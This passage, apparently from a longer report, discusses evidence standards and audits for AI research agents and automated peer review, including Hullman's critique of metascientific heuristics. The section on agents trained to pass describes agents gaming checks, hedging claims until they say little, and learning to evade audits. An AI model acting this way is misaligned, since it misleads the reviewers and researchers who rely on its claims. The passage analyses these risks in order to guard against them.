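A check is easier to justify if it could change a decision. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) calculates the value of a check as the difference between the expected quality of the best decision with its result and that of the best decision without it. As an example, Hullman simulated a reviewer who must decide which studies to flag, using a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to 100 psychology replications.

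| What the reviewer knows | Correct decisions about whether the signal is strong enough | Correct decisions about whether the effect's direction is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the study | 79.4% | 78.3% |
| Whether the result was significant | 84.3% | 78.3% |
| Whether an exact replication succeeded | 86.2% | 78.3% |
| Both | 92.5% | 78.3% |

The two checks together are worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values for judging the strength of the signal. They are worth nothing for judging the direction of an effect, because the direction is more likely to be right than wrong even after two bad results, so the reviewer makes the same decision with or without them. This calculation treats trusting a wrong direction and flagging a right one as equally bad. If trusting a wrong direction did much more harm, the checks could become valuable for judging direction too.

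The value of the boundary search in the invented case also depends on who will use the result. The search is useless to a developer who will never have more than 10,000 examples, but essential to one who has 150,000. A developer trying out a recipe that is easy to undo might need only the leakage search and a few fresh seeds. A laboratory that plans to use the recipe in an expensive training run has good reason to run every check.

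### Agents trained to pass

If developers reward agents for passing the standard, the agents may get better at passing without doing better research. The blind spot makes this especially likely. If 5% of false claims have a fault that no check can catch, 50 out of 1,000 false claims will pass, and training on the verdicts will reward the agent for those 50. Claims with such faults may then make up a larger share of the agent's false claims, so an error rate measured before training would soon be out of date.

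An agent can also pass by adding caveats until it claims very little, as the agents in the shadow evaluations already tended to do. An evidence standard cannot fix this because it does not measure whether a claim is worth making.

Liu and colleagues use game theory to study what could happen to a whole research community. In their model, authors choose between work designed for acceptance and exploratory work, and reviewers choose between superficial and careful assessment. If y is the share of superficial reviews, the advantage of work designed for acceptance is

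α + βy.

If α is −0.3 and β is 0.5, both invented values, authors benefit more from producing papers for easy acceptance once more than 60% of reviews are superficial. Reviewers face a similar choice. As authors produce more of these papers, the reviewing workload grows and a superficial review saves more time.

This feedback can create two stable outcomes under the same rules. In the first, careful reviews and exploratory work support each other. In the second, superficial reviews and work designed for acceptance support each other. A community stuck in the second outcome may need only temporary help, such as audits and rewards for careful reviewing, if the help lasts until the community passes the tipping point. The model's numbers are illustrative and do not show how close any real conference is to that point.

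Random audits can discourage developers from gaming the standard. If a developer gains 1 unit when a false claim passes and loses 4 when it is caught, cheating loses on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds 20%. If audits miss 30% of false claims, the evaluator must audit about 29% of submissions (0.20/0.70) to reach that threshold. The evaluator should also keep some tests hidden from developers and regularly plant new kinds of error to see which ones the checks miss.

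An agent in training has no reputation to lose, so audits affect it only through its reward. If developers add the audit results to the reward, the agent can learn to evade the audits too. The safest option is to keep the final audit out of training.

### The objection from metascience

Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, has a more basic objection. Many of the checks come from a reform movement that began after well-known findings in psychology and other fields failed to replicate. Hullman argues that reformers never showed that preregistration, replication and robustness are general measures of good science, and that building them into AI reviewers would turn disputed rules of thumb into targets.

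Hullman distinguishes two uses of automated checks. Integrity filtering tests whether a work is what it is presented as, for example by looking for fake citations or rerunning the code. Epistemic filtering uses signals such as robustness to rank or reject work by scientific value. Hullman accepts the first use but objects to the second unless developers state the assumptions behind it. Of 40 recent papers on AI and scientific evaluation, 23 linked detectable signals to research quality, and Hullman found that this literature often does not clearly separate the two uses.

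Each of the popular signals can mislead. False results can replicate, as those caused by leakage do, and a real improvement can fail to replicate on a small or noisy benchmark. A statistical test can be valid without preregistration if it corrects for choices made after seeing the data, and a preregistered plan offers little protection if nobody reads it. Hullman cites an analysis of 201 PLOS articles in which only 14% had a review that mentioned opening the preregistration.

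Rewarding these signals could also lead researchers to put less effort into valuable work that is harder to measure, such as better theories or a better definition of the ability being tested. They might also avoid ideas that work unevenly at first. Hullman suggests that a strict robustness filter could have discouraged early work on language models, and notes that Copernicus's model of the solar system was at first less accurate than the one it replaced.

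Leaving the final decision to a person does not fully answer the objection. Reviewers who are short of time tend to rely on the flags that software shows them, and they may have no better idea than its developers of what a flag means. Hullman also doubts that anyone can build a reviewer that authors cannot game, and instead asks developers to state how each signal should affect a decision. For the sensitivity analysis in the invented case, such a statement might be:

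| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the recipe's gain depend on debatable choices in the evaluation? |
| Signal | A positive gain in 21 of 24 specifications |
| Decision | Limit the claim to the metrics on which the gain holds |
| Assumption | Every specification is defensible and tests the same claim |
| When it fails | All 24 specifications share a leak or an untuned baseline |
| Likely misreading | The claim has an 88% chance of being true |
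| Likely adaptation | Agents avoid methods that work well only under some conditions |

The objection is stronger against using the standard as a reward or to rank research than against using it to decide whether someone can rely on a particular claim. Anyone who wants to use the recipe needs to know that the gain disappears with more data, even if that doesn't measure the recipe's scientific value. The gates still depend on disputable judgements, such as setting the smallest useful gain at 0.3 points, so the evaluator should publish the reasons for them.

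The objection is also a good reason to let agents report ideas that fail a gate. If the recipe had gained only 0.2 points, it would not have justified switching, but the new schedule might still have been worth developing. The agent could report the schedule as an exploratory finding, along with the gate the recipe failed and the number of recipes tried, and another researcher could decide whether to pursue it.
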